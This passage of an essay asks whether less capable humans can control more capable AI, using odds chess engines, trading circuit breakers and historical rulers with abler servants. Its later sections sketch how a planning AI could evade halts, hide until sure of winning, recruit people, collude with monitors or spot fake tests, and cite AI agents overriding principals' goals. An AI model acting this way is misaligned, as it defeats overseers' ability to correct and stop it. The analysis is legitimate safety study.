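A head start is also worth more to a better player. The American grandmaster Larry Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, estimated that a 2400-rated player who starts without a knight is evenly matched with an 1800-rated player, a gap of 600 points, while for a 1400-rated player the even match is an 1100-rated player, a gap of only 300.

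### Engines that expect mistakes

Stockfish was a poor opponent for this experiment because its search assumes the best reply to every move. In a lost position, every move therefore looks bad, and the engine tends to pick the one that loses most slowly. An engine that allows for human error can pick a different move.

Let v(m, r) be the engine's expected score if it plays move m and the opponent replies r, and let p(r) be the probability of that reply. The two ways of valuing a move are roughly

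ordinary engine: V(m) = the lowest v(m, r) over all replies

odds engine: V(m) = Σ p(r) v(m, r)

Suppose a quiet move gives the engine an expected score of 0.05 whatever the reply, while a trap gives it 0.01 if the opponent finds the one correct answer and 0.60 otherwise. An ordinary engine chooses moves as if the opponent will find the best reply, so it plays the quiet move. But if people find the answer 70 percent of the time, the trap's expected score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.187, nearly four times that of the quiet move.

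Volunteers applied this idea to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learned by playing against itself. They had it play a piece down against networks that imitate human players, so that it learned which mistakes people make. Each version used 100,000 to 500,000 such games, according to Kaufman's *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. The English grandmaster Matthew Sadler observed that in odds games, finding the best moves matters much less than keeping up the tension, even if that means losing a few more pawns.

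Given enough time, the engine's search still found the answers to its own traps, so the engine stopped setting them. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, solved this by letting the engine examine the opponent's replies only a fixed number of times. After that, the search keeps drawing replies in the proportions it had reached, so the simulated opponent stays fallible while the engine's own moves keep improving. Joshi compared the original and modified searches at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

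| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search, wins | Search-contempt, wins |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Against people online, the new search added about 150 Elo points.

Leela's results at odds improved quickly. In March 2024, using its ordinary network, it lost 3–7 to the grandmaster David Navara at knight odds. With a network for odds play, it then beat the grandmaster Awonder Liang 9.5–4.5 at the same handicap, and scored 14 wins, two draws and two losses in an unofficial match against Aleksandr Lenderman, according to Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024). Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, lost to Leela 14–2 at knight odds. He then lost 9.5–4.5 with an extra rook, Kaufman reported in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. These were fast games. With an hour per player, the 60-year-old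 grandmaster Joel Benjamin beat the engine 4.5–3.5 in January 2025, before Joshi's improvement.

titotal's extra queen would no longer be enough. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* puts the engine's strength without its queen at 2000 to 2700, depending on the time limit. On the website Lichess, titotal had a rating of 1600 in slower games. Even against the lowest figure, he should score about one point in eleven games, whereas he won nine in ten against Stockfish. He had half expected this, since he remarked that a grandmaster might do better than Stockfish at odds by choosing traps that suited the opponent.

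Almost anyone can still beat a chess engine with a large enough head start. LeelaPieceOdds, a version of Leela for larger handicaps, can play without its queen and both rooks. The developers estimate that each point of missing material lowers its strength by about 70 Elo. By their piece values, giving up a queen and two rooks instead of a knight removes another 15.2 points of material, which lowers its strength by about 1,060 Elo. Its game records also show that weaker players need more material, but they are a rough guide because one player rated in the 1400s accounts for more than a thousand games at the largest handicap.

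### Jerusalem and the 2026 challenges

Blitz games can't show whether the engine wins only because people are short of time. On 29 November 2025, nineteen strong players met at a club in Jerusalem to play the engine with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move. There was prize money for wins and draws. The engine ran on Kaufman's home computers, moved at blitz speed and played up to a dozen games at once.

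Of the 38 games, 31 were at rook odds. The engine won 18, drew eight and lost five, which is 22 points out of 31. Turning the Elo formula around gives the rating difference that matches this score:

D = 400 × log₁₀(22 ÷ 9) = 155

The opponents' average rating was 2166, and the engine's results without one of its rooks gave it a performance rating of 2321. That is about the level of a FIDE master, two titles below grandmaster. Many of the players were teenagers who may have been better than their ratings. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* estimates that a fair opponent at this speed would be rated about 2400 at rook odds and 2600 at knight odds. The Jerusalem games give little support for the knight estimate, because the engine played only two games at those odds and won both.

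Every human who won played with at least 97 percent accuracy, as measured by Stockfish, while some lost with 90 to 92 percent. The extra rook was enough to win only if the human made very few mistakes.

Thinking time made a larger difference than which piece the engine gave up. At rook odds in blitz, against some of the world's top 50 players, the engine had performed at 2909, almost 600 points higher than in Jerusalem. The step from knight to rook odds is worth about 200 points by the estimates above. The engine moved quickly in both settings, so the difference came from giving people more time to think. Wiener feared that fast machines would deprive their operators of this time.

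In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to win a 30-game blitz match in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. Players had three minutes each, and later an extra second per move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating was above 2700, won with a total score of 20–14, despite a losing record on his first day. A second challenge, with Leela missing both knights, opened on 21 March to players with at least the FIDE master title. To win, a player had to be ahead overall with at least ten wins, at three minutes per player with no added time.

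The chess programmer Christopher Whittington objected that blitz proves nothing, because people make silly errors at that speed. Kaufman replied in *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026) that the engine's rating would just be several hundred points lower in long games. Jerusalem supports Kaufman, and also shows how much the result depends on the time control.

### From the chessboard to the control of AI

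Most of the ways in which chess is simpler than the world help the weaker side, so they support pessimism about human control. The rules are fixed, so an engine that is a queen down cannot invent a new weapon or bribe the arbiter. Both players also see the whole board. The players in Jerusalem knew that they were a rook ahead and that a game was under way, but a hostile AI, as a commenter on titotal's essay pointed out, would have every reason to hide until it was sure of winning. Chess players can also play again after a loss, and titotal lost dozens of games before he won with an extra rook.

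Chess leaves out alliances, which could help either humans or AI. Outside chess, people can act together and use weaker AI systems they trust against a stronger one, much as the freestyle teams used their engines. But a capable AI could also recruit people, or set them against each other.

Leela became good at odds only after hundreds of thousands of practice games against imitation humans. This gives some reason for optimism, because an AI that had never practised escaping human control might waste its ability, as Stockfish did. But the practice took volunteers only months, and Leela did not have to become better at ordinary chess to benefit from it. A restriction that holds today's AI safely could therefore fail against a system that is no more intelligent but better at exploiting human mistakes.

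The best evidence for optimism comes from outside the games. Kaufman restarts the engine after power cuts and Windows updates, and he chooses its handicap, time limit and opponents. People have also kept some competitions for human players only. Defector's *Javokhir Sindarov Is Putting The Pressure On Gukesh Dommaraju* (2026) describes the 2026 world championship in Geneva, a match between two 20-year-olds, Javokhir Sindarov and Gukesh Dommaraju. Engines have influenced how such players prepare, and Kasparov thought that people were starting to play more like computers, but nobody has had to let an engine compete for the title.

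Humans gave up little to keep control, however, because a chess engine gains no money or staff by winning, and a federation that bans engines or slows the clock loses nothing to a rival that does not. In other fields, owners of faster machines have had to accept rules and pauses that cost them money.

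## Automated trading since 2010: machines faster than their supervisors

Stock-trading programs place and cancel orders within thousandths of a second, and if only one firm slowed its programs down, it would lose money to its rivals. In 2010 and 2012, such programs did serious damage before anyone understood what was happening. People have still kept control of them, mostly by deciding in advance when the programs must stop.

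### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices, which had been falling all day, suddenly dropped to about 9 percent below the previous day's close. They regained much of the loss within half an hour. Two regulators investigated: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. Their staffs' joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), begins its account at 2:32 p.m., when a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

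The company's program aimed to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. This makes sense if heavy trading means many willing buyers, but high-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and sell within moments, were passing the same contracts among themselves. If volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000 in this way, the program's sales rise from 900 a minute to 4,500, although nobody new wants to buy. In the 14 seconds before the low, the high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The company sold as many contracts in twenty minutes as it had once sold in more than five hours.

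At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's computers stopped the fall by pausing trading for five seconds. The exchange does this when investors' stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level, are about to set one another off and push the price out of a permitted range. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completed none of them (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). Prices then steadied and began to rise.

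CME Group, which owns the exchange, objected to blaming the fund company. In a statement quoted in Misunderstood Finance (2010), it called the sale a legitimate hedge that made up 1.3 percent of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9 percent of the volume while it was under way. The company's program also kept selling for several minutes after the pause, while prices rose. So the sale alone can't explain the crash, and the disappearance of buyers probably mattered at least as much. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he never meant to complete.

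Individual shares had no comparable pause across all exchanges, and many kept falling after the futures had turned. Firms' programs withdrew from the market when prices moved unusually, and sell orders were filled at placeholder bids that nobody had expected to use. Some shares of large companies sold for a cent and others for $100,000. That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel trades at prices more than 60 percent away from those just before the crash. This covered more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, but sales at half price stood.

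### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a brokerage in New Jersey, handled about a tenth of American share trading. The SEC's order against it, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes a fault that began when a technician failed to install new code on one of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the exchanges. The new code reused a software switch that had once turned on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight's engineers had moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and they had not retested the function.

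When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which could no longer detect when to stop. It generated millions of orders from 212 customer orders. In 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 1,500 a second. It unintentionally accumulated $3.5 billion of shares in some stocks and sold $3.15 billion of shares in others.

Knight's staff had the authority to disconnect the system at any moment, but they didn't know what was wrong, which caused the kind of delay Wiener had warned about. Starting at 8:01 a.m., the system sent 97 e-mails that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight had not designed them as alarms and nobody acted on them. As trading began, senior staff saw unexplained positions building up in an account. The monitoring screen raised no alarm, did not display the account's limit, and lagged when trading was heavy. Technicians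 then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which made those servers start Power Peg too.

That account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a limit that blocked further orders would have acted within about a second, before anyone could finish reading a warning.

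Knight lost more than $460 million. The loss pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The exchanges cancelled trades only in the six stocks whose prices had moved the most, and left Knight with the rest. Outside investors rescued the firm within days, and it merged with a competitor the following July. It later paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

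### Limits, bands and halts

Knight broke a rule that the SEC had adopted in November 2010, which requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange. Software has to reject orders with an implausible price or size, orders that look like duplicates, and orders that would take the firm past a preset limit on its total exposure. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. Knight's compliance department had concluded that they did after confirming that the controls worked, but it had not asked what would happen if the order-sending system itself failed. In October 2011 the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million because one desk traded on leftover test data, and it responded only by preventing that particular mistake from happening again.

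In 2013, regulators introduced price bands for single stocks. For a large company's shares, the band is normally 5 percent on either side of the average price over the last five minutes. If that average is $100, nobody can trade the shares below $95 or above $105. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops for five minutes. The pause lets people check whether the company has lost value or a program has gone wrong.

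Market-wide halts, or circuit breakers, stop trading in all American shares at once. Exchanges introduced them in 1988, after the crash of October 1987, but took several attempts to set sensible triggers. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022) recounts that the first triggers were falls of a fixed number of points in the Dow Jones index, so smaller percentage falls set them off as share prices rose. On 27 October 1997 a fall of 350 points, by then only 4.5 percent, stopped trading for half an hour. When trading resumed, prices fell again and set off a second halt. Regulators then raised the first trigger to 10 percent, which was too high for the flash crash to set off a halt. Since 2012, a fall of 7 or 13 percent in the S&P 500 has halted trading for 15 minutes, except near the end of the day, and a fall of 20 percent ends trading for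 the day.

Regulators also require preparation. The SEC faulted Knight for giving its technicians no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Since 2018, European Union rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to test their programs and to have a "kill" function that cancels all their outstanding orders at once. In the United States, exchanges rehearse market-wide halts and must report to the SEC within six months of a real one.

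### August 2015 and March 2020

On 24 August 2015 the safeguards made matters worse. Prices had fallen sharply before the market opened, and the E-mini had reached its overnight limit of 5 percent, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). The New York Stock Exchange's own precautions then delayed the opening of many shares, including many held by exchange-traded funds. These funds hold baskets of shares and are themselves traded like shares. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying the fund when it is cheaper. With nearly half of the shares in these baskets not trading, traders could no longer tell what the funds were worth. Fund prices plunged and set off 1,278 trading halts, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*.

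Each safeguard had worked as intended, but together they removed the prices that traders needed to correct one another. This was only part of the explanation, because a large fund that held only shares listed on Nasdaq, a different exchange, was also extremely volatile.

The market-wide halts worked better in March 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic set them off four times. The times and closing prices below come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote with advisers from investment and trading firms.

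| Date in March 2020 | Trading stopped | S&P 500 at the close, compared with the previous close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12% |
| 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −5.2% |

More than 9,000 shares and funds stopped and restarted without serious trouble. About 5,000 options trades went through after the halts began, and the exchanges cancelled them. On 16 March the halt came one second after the opening, before most of the index's shares had begun trading on their main exchange. To prevent this, the trading firm Optiver's *Market-wide circuit breakers* proposed measuring falls from the day's opening prices, but the Working Group preferred to keep the rule unchanged.

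It is harder to tell whether the halts calmed the market. On three of the four days, it closed below the level at which trading had stopped. The Working Group still concluded that the halts appeared to have had a calming effect, and the World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, found that selling pressure eased afterwards. Investment Executive reported that the federation's researchers also found a wider gap between buying and selling prices, which makes trading more expensive. The halts' effect is hard to isolate because nobody can observe the same mornings without them, and governments and central banks were announcing emergency measures that month. The SEC judged the evidence on volatility inconclusive but saw no sign of harm.

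### Why slow people could control fast programs

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom concludes from the flash crash that simple programs can interact in unexpected ways, and that a program will keep following an instruction after the assumption behind it has failed. But he also points out that automation helped end the crash. The exchange's engineers had foreseen that prices might move too fast for a person to react, so they had built in an automatic stop. Bostrom argues that much more intelligent machines will need similar safety measures, because people cannot supervise them moment by moment.

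The exchange's stop was much simpler than the trading programs it halted. It only had to detect that the price was about to leave a range, without predicting what the programs would do or understanding why they were selling. This is a counterexample to the premise that the less capable cannot control the more capable, at least where the more capable system is a trading program.

It worked because an exchange can stop safely. When trading halts, the shares still exist. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American stock exchanges stayed closed until the 17th, and the economy withstood it. Exchanges can also cancel a trade if they act quickly, because a trade is an entry in a record. They cancelled only a few of Knight's trades. Knight's owners bore the loss, which gave the owners of every other broker a reason to want its software tested. Cancelling all the trades would have weakened that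 reason.

Finally, the programs had no goal of keeping themselves running. Power Peg kept sending orders because its counter was missing, and it would have stopped as soon as somebody disconnected it. People did not need to be better traders than the programs to stop them, or even to be necessary for trading. When the New York Stock Exchange closed its trading floor on 23 March 2020 because of the pandemic, trading continued electronically, with the same trading halts in place.

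### Systems that plan, and systems nobody can switch off

A system that plans would undermine the last of these conditions first. If a halt would stop it from reaching its goal, avoiding the halt would serve that goal, even if the system was not built to preserve itself. It could stay just below the trigger, sell before the halt begins, or move to a market that has none. Human traders can do all this too, and economists have long worried that an approaching halt might cause a rush to sell. The World Federation of Exchanges found that traders held back before the halts of March 2020. That is mildly encouraging, but three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, so traders had little time to manoeuvre.

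Limits on orders are harder to evade than price triggers because they apply regardless of why a program places an order. If every order has to pass through a single check that the program can't change, the limits stop a program that tries to evade them as reliably as one that malfunctions. But they cover only orders, and an AI agent that can also send e-mails, write software and rent computers can affect the world in many other ways that can't all be checked in one place.

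Its actions may also be harder to undo. An exchange can cancel a sale made at one cent, but nobody can reverse a death or the publication of a secret. Legal responsibility also deters less as the possible damage grows, because a firm can lose no more than it owns. Losing $460 million nearly ruined Knight, so the threat of a loss a thousand times larger would hardly have made it more careful, and most of that loss would have fallen on other people.

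When people depend on a system, they can't safely stop it, even if the system has no plans of its own. A hospital or an electricity grid can't close for fifteen minutes while its managers think. Knight had a mild version of this problem because disconnecting would have interrupted service to its customers, though that may not have influenced its staff. The trouble in August 2015 also came from dependence, because the funds needed prices from shares that had stopped trading. If an AI system ran a grid, its operators would need another way to supply power before they could safely stop it. They would have to pay for that fallback, and keep people trained to use it, through the years when the AI worked well.

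Regulators could also learn from their mistakes. They set the first market-wide triggers after one crash, loosened them after a needless halt, and tightened them after another crash. Each time the market survived, and investigators could use the trading records to reconstruct events second by second. Adjusting limits after each failure works only if the early failures are small enough to survive and leave evidence that people can trust.

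## Rulers and abler servants: can the less capable direct the more capable?

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, likes to ask people how many examples they know of something controlling a thing much smarter than itself. *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* quotes one interviewer, Alex Kantrowitz, answering "Zero". Hinton himself allows one example. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that the only model we have is a baby controlling its mother (Fortune, 2025).

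Hinton expects any smart AI agent to adopt two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, whatever its main task is. He therefore thinks people should not try to dominate it, and that developers should instead give AI something like maternal instincts, so that it wants to protect people.

Hinton's example of a baby and its mother shows that a weak creature can do well in the care of a stronger one, but not that it can control the stronger one. A baby's crying can get its mother out of bed at night, but only because she already cares about it. The baby can't stop her from having it vaccinated, however much it screams.

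He seems to accept this. According to TechCentral.ie, he wants AI mothers rather than AI assistants because "an assistant is someone you can fire" and nobody can fire their mother. Anyone who wants people to stay in control should prefer the assistant, because people can fire it.

The usual reply to Hinton's question is that people often direct others more capable than themselves. Voters choose governments, ministers instruct civil servants, and shareholders hire managers. A patient can't judge a surgeon's technique but can refuse the operation or ask another surgeon. These cases show that people can control those who know more than they do. But the surgeon mostly has more knowledge than the patient, not more general intelligence, so the cases are much weaker evidence of what would happen if the surgeon could outthink the patient, the hospital and the courts.

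### Hidden knowledge and hidden action

Economists call the party who delegates a task the principal and the party who carries it out the agent. Trouble arises when the two want different things and the principal can't see everything the agent knows or does. The agent may have hidden knowledge, like a steward who knows the harvest was good but reports a poor one and keeps the difference. The agent may also take a hidden action, like a watchman who sleeps through a quiet night and looks as diligent in the morning as one who stayed awake.

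*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies this theory to AI agents and uses the term "agency loss" for the gap between what the principal intended and what the system does. Instructions can also fail to cover a situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, gives the example of a contract for a crop of peas that doesn't specify what the buyer owes if the peas are rotten. Human contracts nearly always have such gaps, and so do the goals that people give to machines.

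A small calculation shows what a master needs in order to keep a servant honest. Suppose the servant would gain G by betraying him, but would lose F instead if the master caught him. F includes any fine or prison term, and the wages he would have earned if he had kept his job. If the chance of being caught is p, he can expect to make

(1 − p)G − pF

This is zero or less, so that betrayal doesn't pay, when

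p ≥ G/(G + F)

With G = 100 and F = 300, the threshold is 100 ÷ 400, or one in four. The master could therefore check one account in four at random. He has to be able to recognise a false account, but he doesn't have to be as clever as the servant.

A cleverer servant makes that condition harder to meet. If his forgeries fool the master nine times out of ten, p is only 0.1 even when the master checks every account, and betrayal is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300 = 60. The master could raise the penalty, but F would have to be at least 900 at p = 0.1 and at least 9,900 at p = 0.01. A servant can't lose more than he has, so if p is low enough, no penalty the master can impose will be large enough.

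The master must also be able to carry out the punishment. Let q be the chance that he can do so once he has caught the servant, and suppose that an unpunished servant keeps his gains. The condition becomes

pq ≥ G/(G + F)

In an armed revolt, p is 1 because everyone can see it, but q may be close to zero. A powerful servant may also have more to gain. If G rises to 900 while F stays at 300, the threshold rises from 25 to 75 percent.

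The formula leaves out loyalty. Many servants would not betray their masters even if they were certain to get away with it. Medieval rulers knew this and tried to cultivate loyalty.

### Slave soldiers in Egypt

Al-Salih Ayyub, who ruled Egypt from 1240 to 1249, belonged to Saladin's dynasty, the Ayyubids. His best troops were mamluks, mostly Kipchak Turks whom slave traders had brought from the steppe as boys. They converted to Islam, trained for years in barracks and received their freedom as adults. Far from their families, they learned to regard the sultan as their father and one another as brothers. Rulers thought this made them more loyal than freeborn soldiers, who might put their relatives first. The mamluk system is perhaps the closest any ruler has come to what Hinton proposes, a strong servant whose affection was instilled by someone else.

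Al-Salih depended heavily on his mamluks. He reserved most grants of land-tax revenue for them and gave the highest posts to his confidants, according to *The Mamlūks in Egypt and Syria* (2011). But he had some checks on them. He imprisoned or exiled several, and freeborn officers still held important commands, including Husam al-Din, his deputy in Cairo.

This arrangement was weak because the mamluks were loyal to al-Salih himself, not to his family. He died in November 1249, while King Louis IX of France was invading Egypt. In *Louis IX and the transition from Ayyubid to Mamluk sultanate*, El-Merheb (2024) recounts how little the sultan had trusted his only surviving son, Turanshah. Al-Salih told Husam al-Din that "no good will come of him" and asked him to keep the throne vacant until the caliph in Baghdad chose someone suitable. The story comes largely from a chronicler who was Husam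 al-Din's friend, so it may flatter him.

Al-Salih's widow, Shajar al-Durr, put Turanshah on the throne anyway, with the mamluks' support. In February 1250 a mamluk regiment defeated the crusaders at Mansura. Turanshah arrived later that month and began giving the best positions to men he had brought with him. On 2 May a group of mamluk officers killed him. El-Merheb argues that the crusade had given the mamluks repeated opportunities to present themselves as Egypt's protectors.

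By then no force in Egypt could have punished the Mamluks, and they would have lost their posts if they had stayed loyal to Turanshah. They ruled Egypt until 1517, but their sultans never found a reliable way to control their own officers. In 1260, officers murdered Sultan Qutuz within weeks of his victory over the Mongols.

Nothing suggests that the mamluks were more intelligent than the Ayyubids. They had weapons, organisation and a master who had left himself nobody else to call on. Their upbringing had made them loyal enough not to overthrow al-Salih, but that loyalty did not extend to his successor. An AI system devoted to its first developers could cause similar trouble when a government, a court or a new owner tried to redirect it.

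Egypt may be part of a wider pattern. Blaydes and Chaney (2013), in *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise*, compared how long monarchs in Western Europe and the Islamic world stayed in power. Reigns were about equally long in the eighth century, but Christian kings later ruled for longer than Muslim sultans. Blaydes and Chaney argue that European kings were more secure because they accepted limits on their power. These kings raised armies through local lords, who could demand something in return, while sultans imported soldiers and so had less need to bargain with local notables.

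If this is right, a sultan who bought soldiers to free himself from his nobles also weakened the people best placed to protect him from those soldiers. But the two regions differed in other ways, including their rules of succession, which could explain part of the gap. Historians also disagree about whether "feudalism" describes a single system, a dispute that *Feudalism as a Contested Concept* addresses.

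### The mayors of the palace

The Merovingian kings, who ruled the Franks in what is now France and western Germany, lost control over the course of generations. They depended on an official called the mayor of the palace, who managed the royal household and, through it, the court and much of the government.

At first the mayor faced good checks on his power. The king appointed him from among several powerful families, and the different Frankish kingdoms had their own mayors. In the 650s a mayor named Grimoald apparently put his own son on the throne of Austrasia, the eastern kingdom. Rivals from Neustria, the western kingdom, captured and executed Grimoald.

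A century later nobody could have done this. After the battle of Tertry in 687, Grimoald's relatives came to dominate the office and passed it down within the family. By 718 Charles Martel was mayor of both Austrasia and Neustria, so a king who disliked him had no other mayor to turn to. Charles also had his own army, and his followers owed their fortunes to the land he gave them. When the king died in 737, Charles didn't bother to install another.

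Charles Martel's sons put a new Merovingian king, Childeric III, on the throne in 743, probably to quiet their opponents. In 751 one of them, Pepin the Short, deposed Childeric with the approval of Pope Zachary, cut off the long hair that marked him as royal, and sent him to a monastery. The kings had kept their formal authority for 64 years after the battle of Tertry, although they had little control for most of that time. The title still mattered, since Pepin wanted the pope's approval before he took it.

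The picture of these last kings as idle fools comes mainly from Einhard, a courtier of Pepin's son Charlemagne, who had a strong motive to make them look useless. Coming to the throne as children must have weakened some of them, but the dynasty was ruined because its kings could no longer dismiss their chief servant. By 720, even a very able king would have had the same difficulty.

### Civilian control of armies

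Most modern armies could overthrow their governments, and their officers know far more about war than the politicians who command them. Yet the British army has not overthrown its government for more than 300 years, and the American army never has.

These governments depend on their armies for defence, but have kept control of the armies' funding. England's Bill of Rights of 1689 made it illegal to keep an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent, and the American constitution does not let Congress fund the army for more than two years at a time. Officers move between posts, so few soldiers owe their careers to one commander the way Charles Martel's followers did. The state controls pay, promotion and pensions, so an officer who defies it has a lot to lose. The army, navy and air force also compete for the same budget and readily point out one another's failings.

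In April 1951 President Harry Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, who had publicly challenged his policy in the Korean War. MacArthur had far more military experience than Truman and was more popular, but he went home, and General Matthew Ridgway took over his command. Truman needed only another capable general and an army that would follow him, so he could remove MacArthur without winning an argument with him about strategy.

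Ten years later, four retired French generals seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. De Gaulle appealed to the troops in a broadcast. Conscripts heard it on their transistor radios, and many refused to obey the rebels. The generals depended on subordinates just as de Gaulle did, and their revolt collapsed within days.

Civilian control of the military sometimes fails. Chile's army was known for staying out of politics until it seized power in 1973, and Egypt's removed an elected president in 2013. Laws and budgets restrain an army only if people enforce them. An officer considering joining a coup has to guess how many others will join, and in countries with a long record of civilian rule he will usually guess that few will. Civilian control survives there partly because almost everyone expects it to, and that expectation can disappear quickly.

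### Do abler agents cost more?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks decades of economic research on agents who act on others' behalf should calm people who worry about AI. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* he responds to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had described a future in which machines become extremely good at pursuing whatever is easy to measure. Companies would raise profits by manipulating customers, and police forces would reduce complaints instead of crime. Some systems would seek influence for its own sake, until people could no longer recover from a widespread failure.

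Hanson expects agents to earn agency rents, the extra an agent can get because others can't see everything it knows and does. But he thinks these rents should grow roughly in line with the value of the work. If agents keep 10%, the principal gets 90 from work worth 100 and 900 from work worth 1,000. Christiano's scenario requires the principal to end up worse off than before, and Hanson knows of no support for this in the literature.

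That literature identifies many things that make agents harder to manage, such as hidden information, noisy results, and agents who are hard to replace or can easily coordinate, but greater intelligence is not among them. Hanson points out that agents in these models are typically perfectly rational, in effect infinitely smart, and yet the resulting losses are only modest.

He asks readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs help running a kingdom, and doubts that the child would be worse off with abler ministers. History offers examples on both sides. Edward V became king of England at twelve, in April 1483. His uncle Richard, the kingdom's official protector, took the throne in June, and Edward was never seen after that summer. Louis XIV became king of France at four, and Cardinal Mazarin governed for him for most of the next eighteen years. Mazarin made an enormous fortune,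 a clear example of agency rent, but left Louis securely on the throne.

Both ministers were far more capable than the boys they served. But Richard was a royal duke who could become king himself, while Mazarin, an Italian cardinal, could not, so Richard's G in the formula was much larger. This supports Hanson up to a point, because the minister's opportunities mattered more than his intelligence, but it is less reassuring about an agent clever enough to create its own opportunities.

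The models Hanson relies on also don't address this question. They usually assume that the principal is as rational as the agent and knows every action the agent could take. Economists have written very little about principals who reason less well than their agents. They could easily add an action that the principal has never thought of, but the result would follow directly from that assumption. For example, a king is plainly in danger if his cook knows of a poison he has never heard of. The important question is how often AI systems would have harmful options that people haven't thought of, and answering it requires evidence about those systems.

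Most models also assume that courts will enforce the contract. That is reasonable as long as the police are stronger than the agent, but whether they would be is the question in dispute. People would stop using AI systems that they could not hold to an agreement, provided they noticed the problem in time and could still manage without the systems.

Christiano's argument also doesn't require unusually large rents. AI systems could earn ordinary ones, build up influence over many years, and later use it for something nobody had delegated to them. Al-Salih's land grants worked this way. Anyone who compared what the mamluks cost him with what they did for him in 1249 would have thought them worth the expense. The theory measures what an agent takes while doing its job, but not what it does with the proceeds.

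So the economics gives no reason to expect losses to grow without limit as agents become smarter, but no firm reason to rule it out. There is a little direct evidence that AI agents come into conflict with their principals. In a 2023 study described in a reply to Hanson's essay, S. Phelps and R. Ranson found that agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's objectives in a simple shopping task. Those models are now long out of date, and such a task can't measure how the danger changes with ability.

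### Human agents have human limits

The servants in these examples were all people, with human limits. Mazarin could be in only one place at a time, and even the ablest general has to sleep, trust his staff and persuade thousands of soldiers to follow him. A minister who outwits his ruler also faces other ministers of about the same ability, who can explain to the ruler what he is doing. When Truman dismissed MacArthur, he replaced him with another general, Matthew Ridgway. If an AI system were far better than every person at its work, no person could replace it without the work getting much worse.

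Other AI systems might fill that role. Suppose a single monitor has only a one in ten chance of catching a betrayal, well below the threshold of one in four. Three monitors that work independently catch it with probability

1 − 0.9³ = 0.271

which is just enough. But if all three are copies of the same model, they may well miss the same things, and the chance could stay near one in ten. If they cooperate with the system they are supposed to watch, it falls to zero. The rebels in Algiers had to win over conscripts who had their own opinions and their own radios. A system that runs as thousands of copies might not have to win anyone over.

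People have some powers over AI that no sultan had over his guards. Developers can run the same system thousands of times, offer it fake chances to betray them, and retrain it if it takes one. Al-Salih could not test how the mamluks would treat his son after he died. But such tests raise p only if the system can't tell the fake chances from real ones, and more intelligent systems may be better at telling the difference.

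## Two accounts from 2025: gradual disempowerment and AI as normal technology

Egypt's sultans imported their soldiers, so they had less need to bargain with their own subjects. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) applied similar reasoning to whole populations. It argued that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well largely because they could not run without people's work and consent. If AI can replace both, people could gradually lose their influence, even if no machine ever disobeyed an order.

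That April, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) gave a more hopeful account in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expected AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, but over decades and with people in charge. The two accounts differ over whether people would stay in control while AI took on more of their work. Neither depends on a superintelligent machine suddenly seizing power.

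### Institutions that need people

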